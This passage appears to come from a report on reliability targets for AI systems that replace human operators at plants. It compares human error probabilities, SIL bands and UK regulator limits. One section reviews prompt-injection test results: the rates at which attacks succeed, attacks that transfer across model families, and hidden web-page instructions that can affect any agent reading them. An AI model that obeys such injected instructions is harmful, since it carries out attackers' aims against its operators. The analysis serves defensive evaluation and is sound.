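Safeguards outside the model can greatly reduce successful attacks. Filters that check incoming material cut the attack success rate in the coding test from 0.56% to 0.18%, and the number of broken scenarios from 13 to 4. In a browser test with 129 scenarios and ten attempts at each, a stronger set of safeguards cut the success rate against Opus 5 from 3.7% to zero. Zero successes in 1,290 attempts implies a success rate below about 0.23% for attacks of this kind, by the 3 ÷ n rule. If attempts at the same scenario tend to succeed or fail together, the limit is closer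 to 2.3%.

These are the developer's own results, and some test conditions made the attacks easier than real ones. Anthropic points out that real attackers usually don't know the details of the system and are more likely to get caught if they keep trying. In the coding test, however, the attacking software had practised on earlier models, so an attacker who practised on Opus 5 itself might do better.

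Models have improved quickly on these tests. In the coding test, Claude Opus 4.8, which came out about two months before Opus 5, failed on 7% of attempts, more than 12 times Opus 5's rate. Anthropic has also stopped using the benchmark from the 2025 contest because its models now resist nearly all the attacks in it. But resistance to known attacks is weak evidence of resistance to new ones. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* notes that OpenAI admitted in December that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

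A regulator would also find it hard to compare developers. A VentureBeat survey from around mid-2026 shows that Anthropic published results by number of attempts, while OpenAI gave a single score for known attacks and Google published no prompt injection results for its models.

### People under deception

People also fail far more often when someone tries to deceive them than their HEPs for ordinary work would suggest. The largest studies are of phishing, in which someone sends an email under a false identity to get the recipient to click a link or reveal a password.

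Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, sent ten simulated phishing emails to more than 19,500 employees of a hospital group over eight months. About 10% clicked a link in the first month, and more than half had clicked at least once by the end. If clicks were independent, an average click rate of about 7% per email would produce that result.

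The failure rate depended heavily on the wording of the email. A link to update an email password was clicked by 1.8% of recipients, and one about a change to the holiday policy by 31%. Deciding whether an email is genuine is a kind of diagnosis, for which SPAR-H's ordinary HEP is 0.01. The employees' failure rate was nearly twice that with the least effective email and about 30 times that with the most effective. Training reduced the failure rate by less than two percentage points.

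In *Phishing in Organizations*, Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2022) followed more than 14,000 employees of a large company for 15 months. About 32% clicked on at least one link or attachment in a simulated phishing email, and about 25% went on to do something dangerous, such as entering a password.

Two small experiments tested hospital nurses, who are more like reactor operators following a procedure than office workers reading email are, because nurses are trained staff who work under strict rules. In one of them, *An Experimental Study in Nurse-Physician Relationships* (Hofling et al., 1966), a caller posed as a doctor and told 22 nurses to give a patient twice the maximum dose on a drug's label. Twenty-one set out to give it before an observer stopped them, although hospital rules did not allow doctors to order drugs by phone.

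Rank and Jacobson (1977) got a very different result in *Hospital Nurses' Compliance with Medication Overdose Orders*. The nurses knew the drug well and could talk to colleagues, and only 2 of 18 were ready to give the overdose. The samples are small, but the 95% intervals do not overlap: 77% to nearly 100% in the first experiment and 1% to 35% in the second. Even the lower rate, 11%, is about 100 times an HEP of 0.001.

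These results don't show whether people or AI agents are easier to deceive. The phishing studies mostly measured clicks, while the contests measured completed harmful actions. The employees also received a fixed set of emails, whereas contestants competing for prize money could watch an agent's response, change their approach and try again. People might do much worse against attackers who could adapt in the same way.

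### Memory, variety and the cost of trying

A person who has just received a suspicious phone call will probably be wary of the next. An AI agent that starts each task with no memory of earlier ones will respond to the 200th attempt as it did to the first, unless other software keeps a record. People can also warn each other. Lain and colleagues gave employees a button for reporting suspicious emails and found that these reports could quickly reveal a new phishing campaign. But wariness has limits, since the hospital employees kept clicking over the eight months.

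Detection can matter more than resistance. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, each failed attempt has a probability d of exposing the attacker, and exposure ends the attack. The attacker's chance of eventually succeeding is:

p ÷ (p + (1 − p) × d)

| Target | p | d | Attacker eventually succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator who often reports attempts | 0.001 | 0.1 | 1% |
| Operator who seldom reports attempts | 0.001 | 0.01 | 9% |
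| AI system that almost never reports attempts | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 50% |

In this invented example, the AI system is ten times as hard to deceive as the operators on any one attempt, but an attacker who keeps trying is far more likely to succeed against the AI system. Software that logs and reports every suspicious input could reverse this result, and it might report such inputs more consistently than people do.

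Operators also differ from one another. The most successful email in the hospital study still failed with 69% of its recipients. Copies of a model are more alike. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same model, the attacks worked again at least half the time for the Claude and GPT families, which is the rate assumed in the example of 1,000 plants. Switching to another company's model may not help much. The selection included 44 attacks that had broken Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, and these worked 44% to 81% of the time on the other models. One template, with small changes, worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models.

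Attacking people takes more effort and risk than attacking an AI model, because someone has to make each phone call and a failed call may alert the plant. An attacker with access to the same model can practise on it privately and quickly before approaching the plant. Anthropic notes that a single hidden instruction on a public web page can affect any agent that reads it, so the attacker doesn't have to pick a victim. But people can be bribed or threatened, which has no direct equivalent for a model.

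### What would a fair human benchmark measure?

A fair benchmark would measure the chance that an attacker with a given amount of time, money and information causes a particular harm before anyone stops the attack. In the tank example, the harm might be that the bypass stays shut when the tank needs water. The operator and the AI system would each face attackers who could adapt their methods to the target, since a trick written for a language model may not work on a person.

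Each side should also keep its normal protections during the test. Operators who would normally call a manager back before acting on an unusual order should be free to do so, and the AI system should have its filters and logs. The results should show the attacker's chance of success after 1, 10 and 100 attempts, and how often a failed attempt raised the alarm. For the AI system, they should also show how often an attack that succeeds on one copy works on others.

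Where attacks succeed fairly often, a few hundred attempts each on the operators and the AI system could show which is easier to deceive. But operators who know about the test will be on their guard, and any one operator can take part only a few times before becoming suspicious, so the plant would have to spread the attempts over many operators and many months. It would also have to repeat the test as attackers improve, whereas analysts have used some THERP values for decades.

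The error rate under attack should be a separate requirement from the ordinary error rate, because combining them means guessing how often attacks will happen. Suppose an AI system errs on 0.05% of ordinary inputs and 5% of hostile ones, while a human operator errs on 0.1% and 2%. The system makes fewer errors overall than the operator if less than about 1.6% of inputs are hostile. If an error under attack does 100 times as much harm as an ordinary one, the system does less harm overall only if fewer than about one input in 6,000 is hostile. The share of hostile inputs would also change, because attackers would send more of them to a system they found easy to deceive.

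## What do operators contribute that an error probability does not count?

A human error probability (HEP) covers only the tasks an analyst has listed. It leaves out the times when an operator notices a fault that nobody planned for and stops it from doing harm. An AI system could therefore make half as many errors as the operator and still cause more failures, about twice as many in the worked example below.

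Nobody knows how often operators prevent accidents, because companies record accidents much more carefully than problems that someone solved. NASA researchers estimate that airline pilots deal with malfunctions more than 157,000 times for every accident that involves human error. But most of those malfunctions would probably not have caused an accident, so the figure is a poor measure of how many accidents pilots prevent.

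### Faults that nobody listed

A fault tree counts an operator's rescue, such as opening the bypass when a valve jams, only if an analyst expected the fault and added a branch for it.

In 1989, an engine on United Airlines Flight 232 broke apart and disabled the hydraulic systems that moved the plane's control surfaces. The crew had no checklist for this. They steered by varying the thrust of the two remaining engines and reached the airport at Sioux City, Iowa, where many people on board survived the crash landing.

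*The Contributions of Human Operators to Safety and Risk Mitigation* (Sarter, Panesar and Bhardwaj, 2023) examines this and 13 other accidents in which crews prevented a worse outcome. Some crews invented a solution, and others, such as the pilots of Air France Flight 066, adapted a standard one. Their flight computer suggested an altitude without allowing for the drag of a badly damaged engine, and they chose a different altitude.

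Sarter and colleagues picked accidents that ended relatively well, so their study can't show how often crews succeed. In half of the 14 cases, the crew also had help from extra pilots who happened to be on board. The captain of Flight 232 thought luck, including good weather and flat terrain, was the most important factor.

In some jobs, surprises are routine. Wallbridge and Lopez Pulgarin describe workers who sort nuclear waste inside sealed boxes. Nobody knows exactly what a canister contains until someone opens it, so nobody can define the whole task in advance.

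### NASA's estimate

In a NASA presentation, Holbrook (2019), in *Exploring Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation*, sets out the calculation:

1. From 2007 to 2016, jets made 244 million departures worldwide and had 388 accidents.
2. Earlier research implicated human error in 70% to 80% of aviation accidents. At 80%, that makes about 310 of the 388.
3. Pilots manage aircraft malfunctions on 20% of normal flights, which makes 48.8 million flights.
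4. Dividing 48.8 million by 310 gives about 157,000.

Holbrook called this a "thought experiment". NASA's *The Important Data You Don't See* (2024) presents the ratio less cautiously. It appeared in the magazine of a pilots' union that campaigns against smaller cockpit crews.

The choice of 80% makes little difference, since 70% would only raise the ratio to about 180,000. The 20% matters more, and it comes from a 2013 report by PARC/CAST, a working group of the US aviation regulator and the industry, which had data from trained observers on 9,155 flights. That many flights make chance variation small, but the observers recorded malfunctions that crews had to manage rather than accidents they averted. Pilots usually manage malfunctions with a written checklist, which an HEP can cover and which software might also be able to follow.

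The ratio also compares unlike things, because it counts every malfunction, however minor, but only those pilot errors that contributed to an accident. Pilots make many other errors that they correct or that do no harm.

A more useful comparison would be between the accidents pilots prevent and the accidents their errors contribute to. That depends on how many of the 48.8 million malfunctions would have ended in an accident if the pilots had done nothing:

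| Share that would have become accidents | Accidents prevented | Compared with the 310 involving error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 4,880 | 16 times as many |
| 1 in 157,000 | 310 | The same number |
| 1 in a million | 49 | About a sixth as many |

Nobody has measured this share. An AI system would handle some of the malfunctions itself, so the first row may seem more plausible for an aircraft with no pilot and no automatic replacement. A reliability target should reflect how many malfunctions the pilots would catch and the AI system would miss.

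### Hollnagel's case for studying success

Erik Hollnagel, the critic of fixed error probabilities, thinks safety managers learn too little from ordinary work. Holbrook and colleagues summarize his argument in *Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation* (2019). Under the usual approach, which he calls Safety-I, safety means the absence of accidents, and managers look for the causes of each accident. Only about one commercial jet flight in five million has a fatal accident, so this approach leaves out nearly everything crews do.

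Hollnagel's alternative, Safety-II, focuses on why work usually succeeds. He argues that it succeeds because people keep adjusting what they do to fit the conditions. Designers cannot foresee every state of a complicated system, so operators handle the unforeseen ones. If managers see all variation in human performance as a hazard, they may remove the adjustments that keep the system working.

Arrivals at US airports show how common adjustments are. Researchers compared more than 10 million flights with the published routes and found that only 12.4% fully followed both the path and the altitudes. An analyst who counted every deviation from the published route as an error would get an HEP of 0.88, even though almost all of these flights landed safely.

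Holbrook and colleagues caution that the flight tracks alone do not show why crews left the route. Sarter and colleagues cite a study of incident reports in which more than 40% of such departures were intentional. Air traffic controllers asked for many of them, for example to keep planes apart.

But a deviation that usually works can still be unsafe. PARC/CAST looked at approaches in which the plane was not properly stabilized, for instance because it was flying too fast. Airlines generally want pilots to abandon such a landing and try again, but crews did so only 3% of the time. The other 97% landed safely, although about a tenth of them exceeded some limit, such as touching down too far along the runway. Studying successes without considering risk could make continuing these approaches look like good judgement.

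### Reliable parts and safe systems

Nancy Leveson, a pioneer of system safety engineering, treats safety as a property of a whole system, including its operators and managers. In *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, Dobbe (2025) applies her ideas to AI and argues that people often mistake a model's reliability for safety. A component can work as its designers intended and still contribute to an accident.

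In 2005, Tuninter Flight 1153, an ATR 72, ran out of fuel and came down in the sea off Sicily, killing 16 of the 39 people on board. Maintenance staff had fitted fuel gauges designed for a smaller model, the ATR 42, which showed plenty of fuel when the tanks were empty. A more reliable gauge of the same type would have given the same wrong reading. The pilots didn't notice the mistake, so having people in the system was not enough to make it safe.

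An AI system could also follow a procedure perfectly when the procedure is wrong for the situation. Its measured error rate would be zero if the test used the procedure as the answer key.

Some organizations run dangerous technology for long periods with few accidents. Researchers studied nuclear power plants, aircraft carriers and the electricity grid to find out how. Dietterich (2018), in *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations*, describes five habits that they found in these "high-reliability organizations":

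- They expect failures they have not seen before, and study near misses.
- They employ people with different kinds of expertise, who can challenge the obvious explanation.
- They always have a small group watching the operation as a whole.
- They practise improvising together.
- They let anyone raise an alarm and stop work.

An HEP for opening a valve covers none of these. If a plant replaces the operator with software that only opens the valve, it loses someone who might report a near miss or stop a colleague's unsafe job. Still, the researchers chose organizations with good records, so it is hard to know how much each habit contributes to safety.

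Dietterich thinks AI systems should take on some of these habits, such as watching for anomalies in their own behaviour and in the people around them. He also thinks nobody should use AI where the surrounding organization cannot be highly reliable. In 15 trials of face recognition at public events, police in South Wales caught 234 wanted people and had 2,451 false alarms. Officers at an event might have time to check each alarm, but an officer who gets the same alarm from a body camera while facing someone thought to be armed does not. The software could have the same error rate in both settings and be acceptable only at events.

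### Operators can also make things worse

Defenders of human reliability analysis can reply that their methods already include rescues. THERP accounts for the chance that an operator will correct an error, and Wallbridge and Lopez Pulgarin cite a 2014 experiment by Inseok Jang and colleagues that measured how often operators fail to correct errors made with on-screen controls in nuclear plants. Analysts can also add a branch for any new fault once someone has reported it.

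This is a good answer only for faults that analysts know about, because they can't assign a probability of recovery to a fault or error that isn't in their model.

A different problem for critics of automation is that operators sometimes turn a manageable fault into an accident, as they did at Three Mile Island. On TransAsia Flight 235, in 2015, one of the two engines lost power shortly after take-off. The pilots misdiagnosed the fault and shut down the working engine. The plane crashed into a river in Taipei, and 43 of the 58 people on board died.

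The same kind of fault can also have different outcomes with different crews. *Flightcrew Response to Aircraft System Failures* (Chandra, Sparko and Kendra, 2023) reviews five accidents, three of which involved flight computers that pushed the nose down because of false sensor data. The crew of Qantas Flight 72 regained control and landed. The crews of Lion Air Flight 610 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 could not, and everyone on board died.

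Chandra and colleagues concluded that experience helps crews manage a malfunction and that time pressure makes it harder, though they call their observations somewhat speculative. The aircraft and their automatic systems also differed, so the outcomes do not measure the crews' skill.

A fair comparison has to count both the accidents operators prevent and the ones they cause. If operators rescue the plant from four unlisted faults a year but turn one harmless fault into an accident, they prevent a net three accidents a year. An AI system that did neither would allow the four accidents that operators prevent but avoid the one they cause.

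### The operator as supervisor

Many plans keep the operator to supervise the AI system. This could preserve some of the rescues, but supervising is a different job from operating and so needs a different HEP.

In *ATO Human Factors Impact Assessment Analysis Report*, Dressler, Holmgren and colleagues (2026) consider trains that drive themselves between stations while a driver watches from the cab. They analysed Swedish operations and warn that drivers will have too little to do, which puts them at risk of boredom, fatigue and loss of skill. They relied on existing research and a comparison of the tasks, and did not measure how much worse the drivers would perform.

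Automation can also change other people's work. In a simulation of Dutch railway operations from the same project, automation increased traffic controllers' workload because information from the automated trains did not fit their existing software and procedures. A risk model that replaced only the driver's HEP would leave out this added workload.

Aviation has longer experience of supervising automation. The PARC/CAST group reviewed 26 accidents, selected because they involved the systems that control a plane's path. In roughly a quarter, the pilots had too much confidence in the automation. In more than half, investigators found that the pilots were "out of the control loop" and not ready to take over. Because of how the accidents were selected, these figures don't apply to accidents in general. The group also concluded that automation had contributed significantly to safety.

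The group found less direct evidence of lost skill. Almost every organization it interviewed mentioned a possible decline in manual flying skills, but few could prove it, because airlines do not usually collect data on how well their pilots fly by hand.

Supervisors get less practice as an AI system becomes more reliable. Suppose an operator opens a bypass 100 times a year. If an AI system takes over and fails once in 2,000 attempts, the supervisor will need to step in about once in 20 years. Simulator training can replace some of the lost practice, but the supervisor still has to notice a failure after years without one.

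SPAR-H gives a rough idea of the possible effect. If the analyst rates an out-of-practice supervisor as inexperienced, the combined HEP for diagnosis and action rises about ninefold, from 0.011 to 0.103.

The supervisor may also face harder cases than the operator did. The operator's HEP was an average over easy and difficult demands. If the AI system fails mainly on the difficult ones, the supervisor will mostly have to step in where the operator would also have been most likely to fail.

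### Half the errors, twice the spills

Suppose a plant fills a chemical tank 1,000 times a year. The operator has an HEP of 0.001 for the listed task, and an AI system has an error rate of 0.0005. Twice a year, a fault occurs that nobody listed, such as a crack in a hose. The operator notices 90% of these faults and stops in time. The AI system cannot recognize them. Every error or uncaught fault causes a spill.

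| Expected spills a year | Operator | AI system |
|---|---|---|
| From errors in the listed task | 1,000 × 0.001 = 1.0 | 1,000 × 0.0005 = 0.5 |
| From unlisted faults | 2 × 0.1 = 0.2 | 2 × 1 = 2.0 |
| **Total** | **1.2** | **2.5** |

The AI system makes half as many errors as the operator, but its use results in twice as many spills. To match the operator overall, it would have to catch 65% of the unlisted faults, since 0.5 + 2 × 0.35 = 1.2. Even with no errors in the listed task, it would have to catch 40% of those faults.

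The result depends on how common the unlisted faults are. The AI system causes more spills if:

u × (cₒ − cₐ) > eₒ − eₐ

Here u is the number of unlisted faults per fill, cₒ and cₐ are the shares of those faults that the operator and the AI system catch, and eₒ and eₐ are their error rates. If the AI system catches no unlisted faults, it does worse than the operator when such faults occur more than about once in 1,800 fills. If they occur once in 10,000 fills, the AI system causes about 0.6 spills a year, compared with the operator's 1.01, and the plant should prefer the AI system.

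If the plant keeps the operator as a supervisor, the operator can catch both the AI system's errors and the unlisted faults. A supervisor who catches 90% of both reduces spills to 0.25 a year, far fewer than the operator had alone. If boredom and lack of practice lower that share to 50%, spills rise to 1.25 a year, slightly more than before the plant bought the AI system.

A plant could estimate these quantities before making the change by asking operators to log each time they stopped or altered a job for a reason outside the procedure. Flight data can reveal some rescues without such reports. Holbrook describes software that learned which conditions tend to come before a plane flies too fast at 1,000 feet. Researchers then looked for flights with those conditions that never went too fast, and found pilots who had acted early to prevent it.

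The plant could also insert unexpected faults in a simulator and compare how many the operators, the AI system and its supervisors catch. A hundred faults would be enough to distinguish a system that catches half from one that catches 80%. However, someone has to think of each fault beforehand, so the test could still miss the kind of surprise that matters most.

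## Should the target come from the operator or from standards for machines?

Targets from the two sources can differ severalfold for the same task, and neither source always gives the stricter one. In the example below, an AI system that had to match the operator would be allowed to fail to respond to three alarms in 1,000. Engineers set limits for machines by working back from the accident rate considered tolerable for the plant, which here allows only one failure in 1,000. But if the alarm sounded less than once every three years, matching the operator would be the stricter target.

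### Software or operator?

An AI system is software, but it may do work that would otherwise require a licensed person. Lohn (2020), in *Estimating the Brittleness of AI*, considers whether the rules for operators or those for software should apply. Regulators approve operators by examining them, requiring supervised experience and checking that they remain fit for duty. Drivers, for example, have to pass written and practical tests and can later lose their licences. Regulators assess software mainly by how its developers specified, built and tested it.

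Lohn thinks licensing AI as an operator is a promising subject for research, but prefers the software rules for the near term because the rules for operators assume that the operator is human. Human operators also vary, so they are unlikely to all fail in the same way, but testing each one in depth would take too long and cost too much. Copies of an AI system can all share a fault, but a developer can test one copy in depth and apply the results to the rest.

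Passing an exam is also weaker evidence of competence for an AI system than for a person. Examiners can ask a trainee a small sample of questions and assume that a trainee who answers well can also do many simpler things, such as noticing that a gauge is too dirty to read. An AI system might answer every question well and still fail at some of those simpler things.

*The Impact of AI/ML on Nuclear Regulation* (2021), a report written to advise the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), applies the rules for people directly to machines. A requirement for enough competent staff becomes a requirement for backup systems, and a check on fitness for duty becomes a check that the system suits a new task. The report describes its examples as speculative and suggests that engineering rules may work better.

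A regulator who treats AI as software can still borrow from operator licensing. For example, an AI system could work under supervision for its first year, and lose its approval if its record is poor or it receives a major update.

### Safety integrity levels

Standards for machines often sort safety functions into levels according to how rarely they must fail. In IEC 61508, a standard that many industries use for electronic safety systems, these are the safety integrity levels (SILs) that researchers have also proposed for driverless trains. There is one scale of tolerable failure rates for functions that a plant seldom needs, such as an emergency shutdown, and another for functions that work continuously. Lohn lists the approximate upper limit of each band, and each band covers a factor of ten:

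| Level | Failures per demand | Failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

Skilled operators do fairly well on the first scale, where their usual HEPs of 0.001 to 0.01 cover the same range as SIL 2. They do much worse on the hourly scale. An operator who performs one action an hour with an HEP of 0.001 averages 10⁻³ errors an hour, 100 times the limit for SIL 1. The comparison is a little unfair, because a SIL counts only dangerous failures of the safety function, while many of the operator's errors are harmless.

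The strictest figure in Lohn's comparison comes from aviation, which allows 10⁻⁹ failures per hour for the most critical systems, or one failure in about 114,000 years of continuous operation. By the 3 ÷ n rule, confirming that rate through testing alone would take three billion hours without a failure.

A SIL applies to a whole safety function, whereas an HEP applies to one person's part in it. In the earlier tank example, the automatic valve failed on 0.002 of demands and the operator on 0.01, but both failed on only 0.00002. That combined rate is within the SIL 4 band, although neither the valve nor the operator would get beyond SIL 2 alone. A car manufacturer can likewise build a function of the industry's highest level, D, from two independent components of level B. An AI system that takes over the operator's part therefore doesn't need to meet the target for the whole function, unless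 it also takes over the valve's part.

### Why machines face stricter limits

One reason for stricter limits is that machines of the same design can fail together, as copies of an AI model can.

The number of machines also matters, but it justifies a stricter limit only if the machines do work that nobody did before, do it more often than people did, or fail together. If 10,000 machines run all year, they accumulate about 88 million hours. They would fail about 880 times at 10⁻⁵ failures per hour, and probably not at all at 10⁻⁹. But people working the same number of hours at the higher failure rate would also fail about 880 times.

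Machines are also easier to test, because a developer can run one copy through more emergencies than an operator would meet in a lifetime. A regulator can therefore reasonably ask for stronger evidence. Easier testing makes a strict limit practical but doesn't show that it is necessary.

Lohn points out that critical systems and their approval procedures developed over a century to allow for human fallibility. This is another reason to use the human operator's error probability as the target for an AI system that replaces the operator.

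But people also make up for machine failures. In the car industry, the required safety level for a function depends on how badly a failure could injure someone, how often the situation arises and how easily a driver could stay in control. For a failure that could kill people in a common situation, the requirement is level B if drivers can easily control it and level D if they can't. Lohn gives approximate tolerable failure rates of 10⁻⁷ per hour for level B and 10⁻⁸ per hour for level D. Removing the driver can therefore raise the standard for the brakes and steering as well as for the software that replaces the driver.

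### How much reliability can a plant claim?

Regulators limit the reliability that a company can claim for either people or software, regardless of its own analysis. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) oversees safety at chemical plants in Great Britain. According to HSE's *Control systems*, analysts typically assume a probability of 0.1 that an operator will fail to take the correct action, even in a well-designed system. HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* lets a company claim at most a tenfold reduction in risk from an ordinary alarm and the operator's response to it.

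For nuclear sites, ONR's *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023) sets limits for software:

| Claim | Lowest failure probability usually accepted | Regulator |
|---|---|---|
| Operator's response in a well-designed system | 0.1 | HSE |
| The same, with exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training | 0.01 | HSE |
| Computer-based system without a robust justification | About 0.3 | ONR |
| Several low-integrity computer-based systems in one accident sequence | About 0.1 in total | ONR |
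| Any single computer-based safety system, with a full justification | 0.0001 | ONR |

The usual figure for an operator's response to an alarm is one in ten, 100 times the familiar one in a thousand. It is higher partly because the operator has to diagnose the problem as well as take a simple action. The rest of the difference is probably caution. According to IGEM, the professional body for UK gas engineers, the lower the HEP a company claims, the more rigorously it has to make sure that a competent operator is always available.

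For nuclear operators, ONR's *Human Reliability Analysis* (2022) advises inspectors to look closely at any single or combined HEP below 0.00001. ONR also expects analysts to set a minimum for the combined probability of the human errors in an accident sequence. Similarly, the NRC has analysts apply a minimum value at the end of a SPAR-H calculation.

To claim a failure probability below 0.3 for software, a company has to show that its developers worked to a high standard and that an independent team checked the result. ONR also strongly recommends statistical testing, and generally expects 95% to 99% confidence in the claimed probability. For the lowest permitted claim, 0.0001, that means about 30,000 to 46,000 tests without a failure.

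AI systems may have trouble meeting the other requirements. The ONR report on AI raises the question of how anyone could completely check a system whose specification is partly hidden in its training data. An AI system with an excellent test record could therefore get little credit. A plant that applied both regulators' rules might have to assume a failure probability per alarm of 0.3 for the system and 0.1 for the operator, even if tests showed that the system was far more reliable.

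These limits would make poor parity targets. Assuming that an operator fails once in ten times is cautious when a plant relies on the operator, but the operator may really fail only three times in 1,000. A replacement allowed to fail once in ten times could therefore be much less reliable than the operator.

When a plant needs different systems for its most important safety functions, ONR wants at least one of them to be non-computer-based. It also expects designers to minimize their reliance on people. The report on AI suggests that this second principle may assume machines are more reliable than people, which developers would have to demonstrate for an AI system.

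### One alarm, two targets

Suppose the level in a chemical tank rises too high once a year on average. An alarm sounds, and the operator has to stop the pump. If the operator fails, a separate automatic trip should close the inlet valve, but the trip fails one time in 100. If both fail, the tank overflows and causes a serious accident. The owners will tolerate one such accident in 100,000 years, or 10⁻⁵ a year.

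The operator has an HEP of 0.003 for responding to the alarm. Under parity, an AI system may also fail on 0.003 of alarms.

An engineer who treats the response as a machine's safety function starts from the tolerable accident frequency instead:

target = tolerable accidents per year ÷ (demands per year × failure probability of the second barrier)

target = 0.00001 ÷ (1 × 0.01) = 0.001

With the operator, the plant can expect 1 × 0.003 × 0.01 = 0.00003 accidents a year, three times as many as the owners will tolerate. An AI system that was only as reliable as the operator would leave that rate unchanged, so the system must make errors at most a third as often.

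Different assumptions change the two targets in different ways:

| Assumption | Parity target | Target from tolerable accidents |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | 0.003 | 0.001 |
| Operator's HEP is really 0.009 | 0.009 | 0.001 |
| Operator's HEP is really 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Alarm sounds ten times a year | 0.003 | 0.0001 |
| Alarm sounds once in ten years | 0.003 | 0.01 |
| Automatic trip fails once in 20 times | 0.003 | 0.0002 |

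The second and third rows use the ends of the HEP's 90% range, assuming an error factor of 3. With an error factor of 10, the parity target could range from 0.0003 to 0.03. The other target does not depend on the HEP.

A target derived from standards for machines depends on the number of alarms, unlike one set by parity with the operator. Ten alarms a year would lower the target to 0.0001, the lowest failure probability that ONR accepts for any single computer-based safety system. If the alarm sounded more often, no AI system could meet the target under ONR's limit, and the owners would have to add another barrier or prevent some of the alarms.

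Owners can usually count alarms more easily than operators' errors, but the count may still be small. If the alarm sounded ten times in the past ten years, the true rate could plausibly be from 0.5 to 1.8 a year, which gives targets from 0.002 to 0.0005. The calculation also assumes that the AI system and the trip fail independently. Even low dependence between them would make the target about six times stricter.

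The tolerable accident frequency is the hardest number to justify, because it requires deciding how much harm is acceptable. Setting the target at parity with the human operator avoids that decision by accepting the risk people already live with.

A strict target can also block an improvement. An AI system that failed on 0.0015 of alarms would halve the number of accidents, but it would miss the target of 0.001. If the owners therefore kept the operator, the plant would be less safe than with the AI system. They could instead install the AI system and improve the automatic trip so that it failed at most once in 150 times, which would reduce the accident frequency to the tolerable level.

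### Can software have a failure probability?

Safety standards often avoid giving software a failure probability. A pump may wear out at a random moment, but a program in the same state always gives the same output for the same input, so a wrong output comes from a fault in the design. Pai (2025) explains in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* that civil aviation engineers set numerical limits for hardware, but for software they set a level of rigour for the development process, which rises with the harm a failure could do.

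Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases*, argue that a failure probability does make sense for machine learning. Developers can't expect to remove every fault from such a system, but they can estimate how often it will meet an input that triggers one, which depends as much on the inputs as on the software.

Their example is a system that recognizes stop signs and may miss at most 0.2% of them without warning the car. At that rate, it would miss an average of 200 signs in 100,000. To be 99.99% confident that the true rate is lower, the developer must find fewer than 149 misses in a test of 100,000 signs.

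A car tested only on German streets might cross into France. Kläs and colleagues make the worst-case assumption that the system always fails outside the conditions it was tested for. If 0.05% of its inputs come from outside those conditions, the developer has to show a failure rate of no more than about 0.0015 within them to meet the overall target of 0.002. If more than 0.2% come from outside, no test result can show that the system meets the target. An operator's HEP includes no such allowance for unlisted situations, so a machine assessed this way has to meet a stricter standard than parity with the operator, even when its target equals the HEP.

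Pai expects aviation regulators to require both a numerical limit and a level of rigour for machine learning. He works through the example of a camera system that warns pilots about no-entry signs on the ground. Pilots also look out for the signs, so losing the warning counts as a minor failure, with a limit of 10⁻³ per flight hour. A fault tree allocates 0.0004 failures per flight to missed signs. Pai halves this to 0.0002 per sign, because the plane passes two signs on an average flight.

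The calculation does not use the rate at which pilots miss signs. The pilot affects the limit only by making a missed warning less serious, so a system that replaced the pilot's lookout would probably need a stricter limit.

The neural network's error rate per image can be much higher than 0.0002, because it gets 12 images in which to find each sign. If one detection were enough and the errors were independent, it could miss the sign in 49% of the images. But images taken moments apart have the same glare or rain, and the system may need several detections before it gives a warning, so the network would have to miss the sign less often than that.

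### Adding a duty to reduce risk further

A numerical target gives a developer no reason to improve a system that already meets it. Kläs and colleagues therefore propose a safety case with two arguments, one showing that the failure probability is below a fixed limit and the other showing that the remaining risk is as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). The fixed limit is necessary because a developer might take every reasonable step and still produce a system that is too dangerous to use.

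UK safety law already includes a general duty to reduce risk so far as is reasonably practicable. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which covers sites where a major chemical accident could happen, treats this duty as the same test as ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable"). Broadly, a company must adopt a safety measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

Suppose the tank accident would do £100 million of harm and the AI system just meets its target of 0.001. The expected harm is then £1,000 a year. A change that halved the system's failures would save £500 a year. If it cost £100 a year, the owners should make it, even though the system already meets the target. If it cost £50,000 a year, 100 times the benefit, they could reasonably refuse.

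The same principle applies to human errors. A company might show that its total risk would be acceptable even if its operators failed every time, and so decide not to study their errors. ONR's guide warns inspectors about this argument, because the company could be ignoring practical ways to prevent the errors.

Showing that an AI system's risk is ALARP is harder. Developers of ordinary software often do it by following accepted standards, but the ONR report found that these were much less developed for AI. What is reasonably practicable can also change quickly as models improve, so a plant might have to repeat the argument whenever a safer model came out. But every replacement would need new tests, and their cost is part of deciding whether the change is reasonable.

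The operator's performance can still provide the fixed limit. Kläs and colleagues allow developers to derive the limit from the positive risk balance described earlier, or from the principle that a technical system should add very little to the risk of death people already face. The ONR report also suggests using human performance as a benchmark. According to the report, a plant replacing people with automatic monitoring would likely have to show that the new system was at least as good, and probably better, to justify the change.

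A regulator could also require both parity with the operator and the target derived from the tolerable accident rate. The stricter limit would be 0.001 for an alarm that sounds once a year, and the operator's 0.003 for one that sounds once in ten years.

The ALARP duty alone might not preserve parity in that second case. If an AI system that failed on 0.01 of alarms replaced the operator, the plant could expect an extra 0.1 × (0.01 − 0.003) × 0.01 = 0.000007 accidents a year, or £700 of harm. Employing an operator costs far more than that, so the owners could argue for the less reliable system purely on cost. To stop the plant from giving up protection it already had, a regulator would need to make parity a separate requirement.
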